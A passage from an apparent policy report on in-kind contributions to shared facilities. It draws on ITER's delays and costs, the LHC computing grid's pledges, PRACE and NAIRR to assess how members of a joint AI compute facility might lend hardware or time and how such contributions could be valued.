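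Some defects appear only during assembly. In 2022 ITER found that several vessel sectors were not shaped precisely enough to weld. Pipes on the thermal shields had also corroded and cracked because the welds reacted with an acid the manufacturer had used to wash the metal. ITER stopped assembling the vessel, removed a module it had already installed and began repairs that affected about 20 kilometres of pipe. In a later presentation, ITER listed repairs to four sectors at the site and to a fifth that was still with its European supplier. Good coils from other factories had to wait during the repairs. The work on the sectors' edges took three years and ended only in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

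A design change can undo work that a member has already delivered. In January 2022 the French regulator halted assembly of the ITER reactor, partly because it doubted that the planned radiation shielding was enough. But more shielding would have made the reactor heavier, and the earthquake-resistant foundation already in place might not have carried the weight.

ITER's managers have few ways to put pressure on a late supplier. In ITER's *Managing risk in a first-of-a-kind project*, Hans-Henrich Altfeld, the project's head of control, compares ITER with Airbus, where he had worked for 23 years. Airbus contracts directly with its suppliers and can use money to influence them, but the ITER Organization has no such leverage over the domestic agencies.

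### Cost and schedule

The table shows the official plan and its revisions. The estimates use different price levels, so they show the direction of change better than the exact size of the increase.

| Plan | Start of operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the main experiments | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About five years later | €5 billion |
| As of 2012 | Late 2020 | 2027 or 2028 | About €15 billion |
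| 2016 revision | December 2025 | 2035 | More than €20 billion |
| 2024 revision | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

(World Nuclear News gives 2018 as the original start date and 2035 for the first deuterium experiments under the current plan.) On these figures, the reactor will cost at least five times the first estimate and start 18 years late. The extra €5 billion was still under review when IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* reported it. Dollar estimates of the total also differ. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* gives an initial cost of $10 billion and two increases of $5.2 billion each, for a total of $20.4 billion. Antena 3, citing the same service, reports a rise from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars.

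The members made these revisions more likely by deciding to start without any *contingency*, meaning money or time in reserve for surprises. Altfeld recalls that some members considered a reserve good practice, especially for a machine that nobody had built before, while others were certain that the project would use up any reserve it had. The opponents prevailed, so the first plan assumed that everything would work the first time.

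News from the site has been better since the 2024 revision. ITER installed the sixth of nine modules in the pit in July 2026, almost six months early, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER expects to install the last in mid-2027. The ITER Council, on which all members sit, reviewed the project again in June 2026. According to ITER (2026), the Council was satisfied with progress under the 2024 plan and announced no further delay.

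ITER also publishes two performance indices. The *cost performance index* is the budgeted cost of the completed work divided by its actual cost, and the *schedule performance index* is the budgeted cost of the completed work divided by the budgeted cost of the work planned by that date. ITER's presentation gave 1.14 and 0.99 for 2024, so the project completed work budgeted at €114 for every €100 it spent and was slightly behind schedule. ITER (2025) later put both indices above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. These are good results, but they measure progress against a plan that already allows for all the earlier delays.

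### How much of the overrun does in-kind delivery explain?

Much of the extra cost came from problems that would have arisen however the members had paid, even with a single buyer and a large budget. The 2001 estimate left out some labour costs, price rises and contingency, and allowed too little time for assembly. After that estimate, the price of steel doubled and that of concrete tripled, as ITER explained in 2017. A design review that began in 2008 added new magnet coils, and the 2012 *Nature* article traced many of the delays and cost increases up to then to this review. In *The ITER Project*, Barabaschi (2024), who has led ITER since 2022, blamed the failure of the 2016 plan on the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts for the first time, and poor quality in design and manufacturing.

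In-kind delivery made some of ITER's problems worse. The project grew from four members to seven, and it acknowledges that this created many more interfaces, where one supplier's part meets another's. An outside management assessment in 2013 blamed the complex multinational structure, inefficient sharing of work, weak central management and too few staff. Only some of these causes come from the in-kind system, since seven governments paying entirely in cash could also have appointed a weak central management.

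Nobody has worked out how much ITER would have cost if its members had paid in cash, so any percentage put on the effect of in-kind delivery would be a guess. The James Webb Space Telescope is a rough comparison. NASA controlled most of that project's money, yet its cost rose from a little over $1 billion to more than $10 billion and it took 20 years instead of ten. ITER's overrun is proportionally smaller, so in-kind delivery can't be necessary for an overrun this large. ITER's recent record supports the same conclusion, because it has improved while the members still deliver their parts in kind. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) attributes the improvement to a reorganisation, revised contracts, repairs and better relations with the regulator.

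The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) in Tennessee suggests that control over money matters more than the number of builders. Six American national laboratories divided the construction of this $1.4 billion machine, which produces neutron beams for materials research. Under the first plan, each laboratory would deliver finished hardware and lend staff to install it. The managers abandoned this "plug-and-play" plan when they realised that problems would arise at every interface and that the laboratories' separate installation budgets added up to more than the project could afford.

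Strawbridge, who worked at the host laboratory, describes what replaced it. All the money went through a central team, which looked for reserves that the laboratories had hidden in their estimates and held a single reserve for unforeseen problems. The laboratories still bought equipment from industry, because their engineers knew it best, but the central team could review large contracts within one or two days. The team also had a say in appraising the laboratories' SNS managers. Eight months before the end of construction, SNS was on time and within a budget set more than five years earlier.

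Strawbridge was assessing his own institution's project, and all six laboratories worked for the same US government department, which could reward or penalise them, whereas ITER's members are sovereign governments. Even so, his advice before the treaty was sensible. He called for a central reserve and warned that in-kind contributions encourage members to act like vendors, more concerned with their own deliveries than with the whole project. ITER started without the reserve. Serrano Martínez reports that by 2016 it had set up a common fund for approved design changes.

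The European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, also a neutron source, falls between the two. It has 13 member countries and had an original construction budget of €1.84 billion in 2013 prices. Its members planned to provide roughly a third of that in kind, a much smaller proportion than at ITER. The hosts, Sweden and Denmark, agreed to pay nearly half of the total, mostly in cash, which gave the central organisation far more of its own money for solving problems. Some deliveries still depended on each other. For example, laboratories in Italy and Britain supplied accelerating cavities that a French laboratory built into larger modules before sending them to Lund. ESS planned to open to researchers in 2023 but later moved the date to 2027. This four-year delay is much shorter than ITER's, but the pandemic and technical difficulties contributed to it, so the project doesn't isolate the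 effect of in-kind delivery either.

These cases suggest that in-kind delivery explains more of ITER's delay than of its cost. The largest known causes of the early cost increases were omissions from the estimate, more expensive materials and a changed design. The time agencies spent waiting for each other's data and parts is easier to trace to how the members divided the work.

### The odds that everything arrives on time

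A simple calculation shows why many reliable suppliers can still make an unreliable project. Suppose that a facility needs seven deliveries, one from each member, and that each has a 90% chance of arriving on time. (These numbers are invented.) If the deliveries are independent, the chance that all seven are on time is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so the facility will probably open late even though every member is usually punctual. The odds are worse with more parts. For 140 deliveries with a 99% chance each, the result is only 24%.

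Real delays aren't independent, because one event can affect several members. The pandemic closed factories in many countries at the same time. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that makes everyone late, and that without a shock each member is on time with a probability of 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%. Each member still delivers on time in 90% of cases overall, but the chance that all seven do so rises to

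0.95 × 0.947⁷ ≈ 0.65

Shared shocks concentrate delays in a few bad cases and leave more cases with no delay. If each member has a 90% chance of delivering on time and nothing else is known, the chance that all seven do so could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

Members can also delay each other. An agency that has to wait for another member's drawings is unlikely to keep its 90% chance of delivering on time. If such waiting reduced every member's chance to 80%, the chance that all seven deliver on time would be about 21%, even if the remaining causes of delay were independent. A member that learns another will be two years late also has little reason to pay its own factory for overtime.

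A reserve of time makes it more likely that every member delivers on schedule. If a few months of slack raised each member's chance of being on time from 90% to 98%, all seven would be on time in 87% of cases. ITER's members gave up this benefit when they started without a contingency.

### Why governments still want to build the parts

Despite these difficulties, ITER's members chose this system because they wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion power plant. ITER admitted in 2017 that it would have been organised differently if the reactor were only a construction project. Each member pays for part of the machine and receives all the scientific results, and its firms gain experience in making some of the hardest components.

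Members that build parts themselves also spend the money at home. ITER counted €4 billion in contracts on European territory. Europe gets a lot of work because its share is large and it is responsible for nearly all the buildings. A minister can defend that spending more easily than a transfer to a foreign laboratory. When the last European vessel sector arrived, Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, praised it as a high-tech component made in Europe by European companies.

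Russia makes similar claims about skills. Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that Alexei Likhachev, the head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, credits the work for ITER with restoring the country's superconductor industry. Officials who run such programmes have an incentive to praise them, and they don't compare the result with what the same money could have achieved in a national research programme. But a firm plausibly learns more from making a difficult magnet than its government would from paying someone else to make it.

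In-kind delivery may also help a project survive political trouble. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite the EU's sanctions. One practical reason to keep a member is that its factories are partway through making parts. Barabaschi told *The Economist* that no member's contribution is indispensable but that finding a replacement can cause delays. The rules on vetoes and withdrawal, covered later, also matter. The protection is limited, though. *Management of Large-Scale International Science Projects* (Cross, Ciarlette and colleagues, 2009) includes the American budget cuts of 2008 among ITER's political setbacks, although Congress restored the money the next year.

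The argument about skills applies to only some members of an AI facility. If a country has companies that make cooling equipment, power electronics or networking hardware, supplying the facility could give them experience and a prominent customer. But a country that bought Nvidia servers and donated them would learn little about making chips.

### Which parts of an AI facility resemble ITER's

Members can test a standard server before delivery and replace it if it fails, which is impossible with a 440-tonne ITER vessel sector that took years to make. A computing facility most resembles ITER where equipment has to fit a particular site or another supplier's hardware. The table is a judgement about a typical large site.

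| Part | How closely it resembles ITER's parts | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | Little, unless a member develops its own chip | The facility opens with less capacity |
| Storage and backup generators | Little | Managers can often find another supplier |
| Network | Standard switches in a layout made for one cluster | Servers can't work together on a large job |
| Cooling | Standard pumps and pipes, but the design depends on the servers | The affected servers stay off |
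| Power connection | Standard transformers in a design made for one site | The site can't run at full power |
| Building | Quite closely, because its design depends on the equipment inside | Everything waits |

The building poses the same problem that Fusion for Energy had with the tokamak. An architect needs to know the weight, power draw and heat output of the server racks. If the members choose the chips two years after they approve the building, the newer servers may need more cooling than the host has installed. The members can reduce this risk if they agree early to limits on power, weight and cooling, and buy only servers that stay within them. Combining different members' chips is a harder problem, which later sections discuss along with the problem of distant sites.

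Unlike a reactor, a data centre can open in stages, which is a great advantage. ITER needs all nine sectors to close its ring. If seven members each build a separate data hall with its own power and cooling, and each has a 90% chance of being on time, then on average 6.3 of the seven halls will open on schedule. The 48% chance that all seven will be on time matters only if the facility can't start without all of them. One very large training run might need every hall, but most other work wouldn't.

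Delays in supporting equipment can nevertheless be very expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers of a one-gigawatt site cost about $5.1 billion a year. If they arrive on time but a member delivers the cooling system six months late, the facility loses about $2.6 billion worth of server time, while the cooling equipment costs only about $1.5 billion. A donated cooling system that is six months late could therefore cost the members more than buying one. They could postpone the server order, but only if they learn of the delay early enough and the supplier agrees.

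Giving a member credit for such equipment without safeguards would therefore be unwise. ITER's rule of giving credit only for completed parts is a good start. The members could also let the facility's managers buy a replacement once a delivery is later than an agreed limit and charge the cost to the member that failed to deliver. The managers would need a central reserve to pay for the replacement immediately, since the dispute over who owes what could easily last longer than the delay.

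## Members that lend computing time or existing machines

Some members of a shared AI facility will already own a supercomputer, and they can promise the other members computing time on it instead of handing over the machine. The drawback is that the owner still controls the machine and can withdraw the promised time.

The wording of such a promise affects who bears the risk of breakdowns. Suppose Germany lent a tenth of the time on JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that comes to

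0.1 × 24,000 × 8,760 ≈ 21 million GPU-hours.

If the machine is out of service for 10% of the year, a borrower entitled to a tenth of the running time gets only 18.9 million hours. If the borrower is entitled to a fixed 21 million hours, it still gets all of them, but Germany has to give up 11% of the running time instead of 10%.

### How physicists pool their computers

The largest scheme of this kind is the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which stores and processes data from the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre, counts 167 sites in 42 countries, with more than a million processor cores. CERN runs the central site. Fourteen large regional centres (Tier-1) keep long-term copies of the data, and smaller Tier-2 centres mainly run simulations and analysis. Sinervo (2024) reported that the Tier-2 centres delivered half of the processing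 in 2023, the Tier-1 centres 30% and CERN 20%.

Physicists had technical reasons for spreading the computing across sites, such as the volume of data and the need for backups. Andreeva (2025), in *WLCG, status and plans*, points out that this design also suits governments, which can build up data centres and expertise at home while supporting an international experiment.

Each funding agency signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN. Under an early draft, LCG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), the agreement is not legally binding, each centre pays its own costs, and the centres promise only their best efforts within their funding. The numbers are in annexes, which the members update regularly. They avoid changing the main text because any change would require a long round of new signatures (Meinhard, *Collaboration Board Meeting*, 2024).

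Each year, the experiments request processing power, disk space and tape about 18 months before they need them. A scrutiny group checks the requests against past use and reports to a review board of funding agencies, which meets every April and October. In April 2026 the group reported on use in 2025, plans for 2026 and requests for 2027. According to KEK's *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), the group also called on the experiments to monitor the processor time they lose to failed jobs and to manage unused data better. Lenders have good reason to want such checks, because users can easily waste computing time they don't pay for.

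Each centre, or group of centres, then makes its *pledge* by entering two or three numbers per experiment in a register. WLCG lists an Austrian group's 2025 processing pledges as 14,300 units for ALICE, 9,600 for CMS and 1,800 for ATLAS. The units come from a benchmark based on physics software. WLCG's *Resource Pledging Process* (2018) gives the pledge period as 1 April to 31 March and assumes that the experiments use the processors evenly throughout. The process is deliberately simple, partly because in some countries managers rather than technical staff decide what to pledge.

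Acceptance depends on whether the experiments can use what a member offers. Under the 2004 draft, a Tier-1 centre must meet a minimum size, smaller centres must join with others, and lenders must supply the staff that users need. WLCG's *Offered resources not matched to requirements (e.g. HPC, GPS, etc)* lists the risk that funding agencies will insist on giving supercomputer or GPU time that suits only some of the work. *WLCG Workshop on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Smirnova, Di Girolamo and Letts, 2026) reports that no LHC experiment was ready to request or accept pledges of GPUs in April 2026. The experiments still had to adapt their software, and the grid needed agreed ways to benchmark GPUs and account for their use. An AI facility would prefer GPUs, but it too would need to test its software on a machine before giving the owner credit.

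*Scheduling* requires the owner to program its priorities into the software that decides which job runs next. In 2010 the British Tier-1 centre configured its scheduler to give LHC users either their full pledge or 90% of the available capacity, so it always met the pledge. GridPP (2010), the British collaboration that runs the centre, noted that it could not deliver a tenth of its processing capacity to other users at the time, so in effect the local users absorbed the shortage.

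For metering and reporting, the 2004 draft distinguishes between what a centre pledged, what it made available and what the experiments used. The centre gets credit for what it made available. If it pledges 100 units and provides 90, of which the experiments use 70, it has contributed 90. This protects a lender from weak demand, but it also gives full credit for capacity that nobody wants, which makes the acceptance test more important.

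The Tier-1 centres also have reliability targets, since capacity is of little use if the service keeps failing. WLCG's *Problem Response Time and Availability targets* require 99% availability for receiving data from CERN while the accelerator runs. For other essential services, a centre must respond to an interruption within two hours during prime service hours. GridPP (2014) reported that the British centre's availability rose from 92% in 2009 to 99.5% in 2013.

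The draft has no fines for a shortfall. If the remaining capacity is too small, the review board can ask for more contributions or require the experiments to reduce and prioritise their requests. A funding agency must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and a departing centre must keep its stored data accessible for at least 12 months after its other services end.

### What the grid delivers

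These weak obligations have produced a great deal of computing. By Sinervo's figures, the experiments used the equivalent of about 1.5 million cores running throughout 2023, and all four had far more processing than was pledged to them. Campana (May 2024) put the extra capacity at WLCG sites at more than 40%. The four Nordic countries that share a Tier-1 centre met their pledges in 2025, according to NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility*.

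Some of the surplus probably reflects cautious pledging, since a centre looks generous if it delivers more than it promised but has to explain a shortfall. The University of Bern cut its April 2026 pledge to 1,000 units, although it had about 8,000 cores online (UniBE (2026) gives no reason for the cut). At the average rate for 2023, about 110 cores could supply 1,000 units. The experiments can use the surplus, but they can't safely rely on it when planning.

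Bouvet and Duflot (2026), in *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR*, report that wafers for flash memory cost about 250% more than a year earlier, and that prices were still rising by roughly 35% a quarter. In spring 2026 the review board halved the increases in disk space for CMS and ALICE. According to WLCG, by June the LHC's scientific committee wanted concrete proposals for narrowing the gaps between what the experiments needed, what members had pledged and what they had installed.

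A contributor's pledges can run longer than its funding, as two American examples show. ALICE-USA (2026) had a plan for 2026 until, in its words, "Budget and AI price disaster happened to it". It had been unable to buy hardware in 2025, and its allocation on the supercomputer Perlmutter had fallen to less than half of the previous year's. The American Tier-2 sites for ATLAS expect a period with no hardware funding. *Facility Priorities During LS3* (Luehring and De, 2026) therefore describes a plan to meet the pledges for both 2027 and 2028 with money that runs out in 2026, and to complete the purchases by the end of January 2027.

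Physicists could buy much of this processing power and house it at one site. Bouvet and Duflot cite an estimate that all the processors CMS needs for the start of the collider's next run, due in 2030, would cost about CHF 100 million, fit into 170 racks and draw 5 megawatts. They would provide nearly twice the processing that all four experiments used in 2023, although the estimate excludes storage and staff. The grid is therefore a political achievement as well as a technical one, because it lets dozens of governments support the work through their own institutions. An AI site that draws a gigawatt would also use 200 times as much power as these processors.

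A shared facility still needs cash when members lend computing time or machines, because it has to pay staff, including people to answer calls at night. The Nordic countries pledge hardware at their own centres, but they also pay into a common budget of NOK 15.4 million a year, about half of it for operations.

Members of the grid have a strong reason to keep their pledges because their own physicists need the results, but they have no firm rule for dividing the burden. Britton (2024) listed a draft proposal to compare pledges with each experiment's authorship. Japan, for example, provides 3.1% of ATLAS's authors, so by that measure it should supply about the same share of the experiment's computing.

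### PRACE and the burden on the hosts

The burden on lending members became a serious problem for PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each committed computing time worth €100 million for the first five years, starting in 2010. Scientists from other countries could apply to use it for free, and reviewers chose the best projects. PRACE grew to about 25 members, but only those four countries and, later, Switzerland supplied its large machines.

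The hosts had to buy, power and staff the computers. Members that hosted no computer paid subscriptions towards running the association, and EU grants supported training, software and help for users. Because reviewers awarded time on merit, no host could be sure that its own scientists would get back as much time as it gave. If a host lent €20 million of time in a year and its scientists won €12 million of time across all the machines, its taxpayers in effect gave €8 million to research elsewhere.

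This was good for science but hard to defend to a finance ministry. When the first period ended in 2015, the hosts wanted other members to share the operating costs. The second period did not begin until 2017, and the five hosts still provided the machines. Sharing time on national computers also did not help members buy a larger one together.

EuroHPC, founded in 2018, gradually replaced PRACE as the main route to Europe's largest public machines, while PRACE continued as an association for users and computing centres. EuroHPC does not credit lent access time as a state's contribution. PRACE had run a respected system for choosing projects for more than a decade, so it had more difficulty persuading a few countries to keep paying for computing hours than sharing them out.

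### Chips, credits and time from firms

Technology firms can also lend computing time, as they did quickly during the pandemic. The White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in March 2020. Through it, IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered computing time alongside American universities and national laboratories, and chip makers such as Nvidia contributed expertise. AMD donated complete systems built with its chips to research institutions through a separate fund.

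Researchers submitted a single proposal. A panel reviewed it, and a second group matched successful projects with a suitable machine. The consortium grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Its advertised capacity, which reached about 600 petaflops (600 million billion calculations a second), was the combined peak speed of the members' systems, not the computing power researchers used. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for about 200 petaflops but continued to do other work.

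The donated computing time was for COVID-19 research only, and the researchers had to publish their results. Each provider kept control of its system and applied its own terms. These arrangements were adequate for an emergency in which everyone had the same goal. For the next emergency, a 2021 US government plan proposed a standing National Strategic Computing Reserve, with agreements made in advance.

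The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024, applies a similar model to AI research. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, plus up to $250,000 for work at colleges that mainly serve minority students. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its models.

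These amounts are small for a national facility. In 2023 a government task force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the Nvidia and Microsoft gifts together come to about 2% of that. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, Microsoft's credits would buy 5 million hours, or about 570 GPUs for one year. The amount of computing a credit buys also depends on the firm's own prices, and researchers can't spend it with a cheaper competitor.

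All 35 projects in the pilot's first round, in May 2024, received time on public machines, 27 on computers funded by NSF and eight on Department of Energy systems. FedScoop reported more than 490 projects in 2025, with contributions from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. NSF reported more than 800 projects by 2026, but these counts do not measure how much computing each project used.

NSF is setting up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Congress has still not established NAIRR in law, though MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would do so. The pilot's record supports using donations to widen access for academics, many of whom need only modest amounts of computing time. It gives much less reason to think that firms would donate enough to train a frontier model that might compete with their own.

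In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a mechanism for matching in-kind AI contributions with those who need them (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026, *Financing the AI Triad*).

### Which AI work can run on borrowed time

A large total of borrowed hours can be useless for a large job unless the members can train across distant sites. Suppose ten members each lend 20% of a machine with 10,000 accelerators. Together they provide about 175 million accelerator-hours a year. A training run that uses 50,000 accelerators for 30 days needs 36 million accelerator-hours, about a fifth of that total. But each lender offers only 2,000 accelerators at a time, so the run would take about two years on one lender's share, even if using fewer chips lost no efficiency.

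A lender could make the same hours more useful by giving its entire machine for 73 days instead of a fifth of it all year, which would allow a much larger run. Its own users would have to wait or work on other members' machines during that time.

The table is a judgement about typical cases.

| Work | Fit with lent time | What the borrower needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experiments and preparing data | Good | Jobs small enough for one lender's machine |
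| Evaluation, which tests what a model can do | Good | The same software at each site, and permission to copy the model there |
| Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data | Usually good | From a few accelerators to several hundred at once |
| Serving users | Good if the pledge is firm | Steady capacity day and night, with a second site in reserve |
| Training a large model from scratch | Poor, unless one lender gives a large block | Thousands of closely connected accelerators for weeks or months |

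Older chips can be adequate for some of this work. In Futurium's *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, the independent contributor Gintautas Vindašius proposes using earlier generations of GPUs for fine-tuning and for running finished models while Europe builds new sites. This is sensible if the models fit in the older chips' memory and the electricity does not cost more than the work is worth.

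### Lenders' incentives and the terms of the loan

An owner will prefer to lend the hours it needs least. Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI site, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the other members credit an idle hour at its full cost, the lender may spend only about seven cents on electricity for each dollar of credit, whereas it would have to spend the full dollar if it contributed cash. Owners have even more reason to offer old machines, which they may have planned to switch off.

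Lenders are also likely to withdraw hours when borrowers most want them. If a new technique raises demand for accelerators at every laboratory, the lender's own scientists will want theirs back. High energy prices can also lead many lenders to cut hours at once. Campana attributes a drop in WLCG's delivery in the winter of 2022/23 to the energy crisis.

A yearly total does little to prevent this. A lender could meet a 20% pledge by giving 35% of its machine in the quiet half of the year and 5% in the busy half. The members could instead set a minimum for every month and a minimum number of accelerators that the borrower must be able to use together. WLCG's flat yearly pledge serves a similar purpose, although Britton's draft proposals would allow finer divisions of the year. Those would suit lenders whose capacity varies, but an AI team with a fixed release date would probably prefer the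 flat pledge.

The agreement should also name the type of accelerator and a date after which the lender must replace it or accept less credit. Otherwise the pledged chips could be obsolete by the fifth year. The scheduler must enforce the borrower's priority, as it did at the British centre, because an administrator could easily break an informal promise during a busy week. The facility's managers should be able to check the usage records and run test jobs without warning.

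A member that lends a machine should give notice of recall that is longer than the jobs the machine runs. Training software can save its progress at intervals, so a sudden interruption need not destroy all the work. If a job uses 2,000 accelerators and saves every hour, an interruption loses about 1,000 accelerator-hours on average. Redoing that work is much easier than finding another 2,000 accelerators for a job with a month left to run. For a service with daily users, the members would need a second lender ready to take over.

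Compensation for withheld hours has to follow the market price to be effective. Suppose a lender must pay €2 for each hour it withholds, but a shortage has raised the price of an hour to €4. The lender gains €2 an hour by breaking its promise, and the borrower can replace only half of the missing time. If the lender instead owes the current price of replacement hours, it has no such incentive. Collecting the money from a government may be difficult, so the members could require a deposit or deduct the debt from the lender's own access to the facility.

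Borrowers must also trust the lender with their data and models. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, recommend agreeing in advance on jurisdiction, physical access, audits, the handling of security incidents and a workable way to leave. These terms matter more for AI than for most particle physics, because someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) can run the model elsewhere.

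Strict terms will put some lenders off. If WLCG had fined members for missing a pledge, fewer countries might have joined, and its experiments would then have lost some of the surplus they now receive. An AI facility could accept both firm hours, which the lender can't recall, and spare hours, but give full credit, and therefore full access rights, only for the firm ones. Spare hours could earn a smaller credit after the borrowers have used them. The managers would schedule training and public services on the firm hours and leave the spare ones for evaluations and small experiments that can wait.

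## Putting a common value on chips, power, buildings and money

Members argue over credit for in-kind contributions because the giver counts what it spent, while the facility counts what it would have paid. Suppose a research ministry spends €300 million on servers from a national manufacturer, and the facility's managers could have bought equally fast ones for €240 million. The ministry wants credit for the full €300 million. The other members reply that €240 million in cash would have served them just as well. If the other members together give €1.2 billion, the ministry's share of the total is 20% with the servers valued at €300 million and 16.7% with them valued at €240 million.

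### Four valuation bases

The table compares four ways to value a gift. The last column is a judgement.

| Basis | What earns credit | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's cost | The money the member spent | Members with expensive suppliers |
| List price | The seller's published price | Members that buy at a discount or make the equipment themselves |
| Replacement price at acceptance | What the facility would pay for an equivalent on the day it accepts the gift | Cash contributors if prices fall, and hardware givers if prices rise |
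| Useful output delivered | The computing that the gift provides | Members with fast, reliable and punctual equipment |

The giver's cost is easy to document, but using it to value contributions rewards members for paying more and puts those with low costs at a disadvantage. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a Chinese university charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, 38% less than a commercial platform. SMM attributes the difference to subsidies and cost structures, and warns against comparing the two rates directly. If both lent the same card for an hour and the members credited each lender at its own rate, the university would receive 38% less credit.

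List prices are public, but large buyers seldom pay them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A member that lent chips and was credited at the advertised rate would receive 29% more than at the transaction price. List prices can also change after a member has bought its chips. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* gives the price of one Nvidia workstation chip as about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 more recently. A member that bought early and donated at the new list price would get credit for nearly twice what it paid.

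The replacement price comes closest to what the gift saves the other members. However, it can change between the promise and the delivery, and it overstates the saving if the facility would not have bought the item. The managers could therefore state the most cash they would have paid for a gift, and the members could cap the credit at that amount.

### Measuring useful output

For computing equipment, the members can calculate

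useful output = N × b × a × T

where N is the number of chips, b is each chip's benchmark performance relative to an H100, a is the share of time the chips are available, and T is the period of use in hours. For example, 10,000 chips with a score of 3.44 and 90% availability deliver

10,000 × 3.44 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 271 million H100-equivalent hours a year.

If they were available only 70% of the time, the total would fall to 211 million. A chip that arrives a year late into a five-year agreement provides a fifth less output, so it automatically counts for less on this basis.

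To turn the hours into money, the members need a price per H100-equivalent hour. They can't use the market rent for bare chips, because it also covers electricity, a building, a network and staff. A member that gives bare chips should be credited with the rent minus the cost of everything the others supply. A formula based on useful output works well for lent computing time, but it can't value a site, because a building produces no computing by itself.

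### How the gigafactory tender compares chips

The EU's 2026 tender for AI gigafactories has to compare bids that use different chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) compares them by *normalised price*, the price per chip-hour divided by the chip's benchmark score. Suppose one bidder asks €2.20 an hour for an H100, which has a score of 1, and another asks €6.88 for a chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, which has a score of 3.44. (These prices are invented.) The second bidder's normalised price is €2.00, which is cheaper than the first bidder's €2.20.

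If a bid mixes chip types, EuroHPC JU divides the chips' total hourly cost by the sum of their scores. It does this separately for a managed development platform and for ready-made AI services, then combines the two results in fixed proportions. The lowest combined price gets 100 points. Each quoted hour includes power, a network and support, so the buyers don't have to value those separately.

The benchmark score comes from a formula rather than from running an AI model. For each numerical precision (the number of bits that store a number), the formula is

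P = 1 / (1/(I × B/f) + 1/C)

where C is the chip's calculation speed at that precision, B is the speed at which it reads its memory, I is a fixed number of operations per byte and f is a constant, 0.001. The result is always below both the memory term and the calculation speed, so fast arithmetic can't fully make up for slow memory. The final score is a weighted sum, with 5% for 32-bit numbers, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit. Dividing by the H100's result, 501.08, gives the score.

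Nvidia's advertised peak speeds for the H100 give a result within 0.2% of that baseline, although the tender requires sustained speeds. The H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so it gets no credit for that 22.5% of the weighting. At 16 bits, Nvidia's specifications give P ≈ 1,111 for a GB200 chip and 454 for an H100, a ratio of 2.45, and the ratio at 8 bits is the same. About 29% of the GB200's total comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so a facility that trained models only in 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would credit a GB200 with 40% more performance than it could use.

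Training and serving a model place different demands on hardware. Training runs large batches of calculations across many chips, so arithmetic speed and the network matter most. A model answering a user produces text piece by piece and repeatedly reads its weights from memory, so memory often limits performance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some large models run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while H100s can still give the best value for training.

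The tender's formula has no term for the network or for the amount of memory, so a member that gave 10,000 chips in five separate rooms would get the same benchmark credit as one that gave them as a single connected cluster. Renters, however, evidently pay for good networks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk said in December 2026 that rents were rising for large blocks of GPUs with high-quality networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, where network speed mattered little. Musk was trying to rent chips at the time and gave no figures, but the distinction is plausible.

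A shared facility could improve on this by running its own programs on the donated hardware and scoring training and serving separately. Suppose a chip scores 2.5 for training and 4.0 for serving. If the facility plans to spend 70% of its time on training and the rest on serving, the combined score is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 2.95. If the proportions are reversed, the score is 3.55, so the members should agree on the planned use before anyone offers a chip.

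The tender also adjusts prices for later purchases. EuroHPC JU will keep 20% of the original normalised price fixed and multiply the other 80% by an inflation index and an index of cloud rental prices. If inflation adds 5% and rents fall by 20%, the new price is 87% of the original (0.8 × 1.05 × 0.8 + 0.2). If rents rise by 30% with the same inflation, the formula gives 129%, even though the tender says that the cost per unit of performance must not rise above its original level. The rental index relies on public on-demand rates, which SemiAnalysis finds often change only after contract prices have changed.

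### How quickly chips lose value

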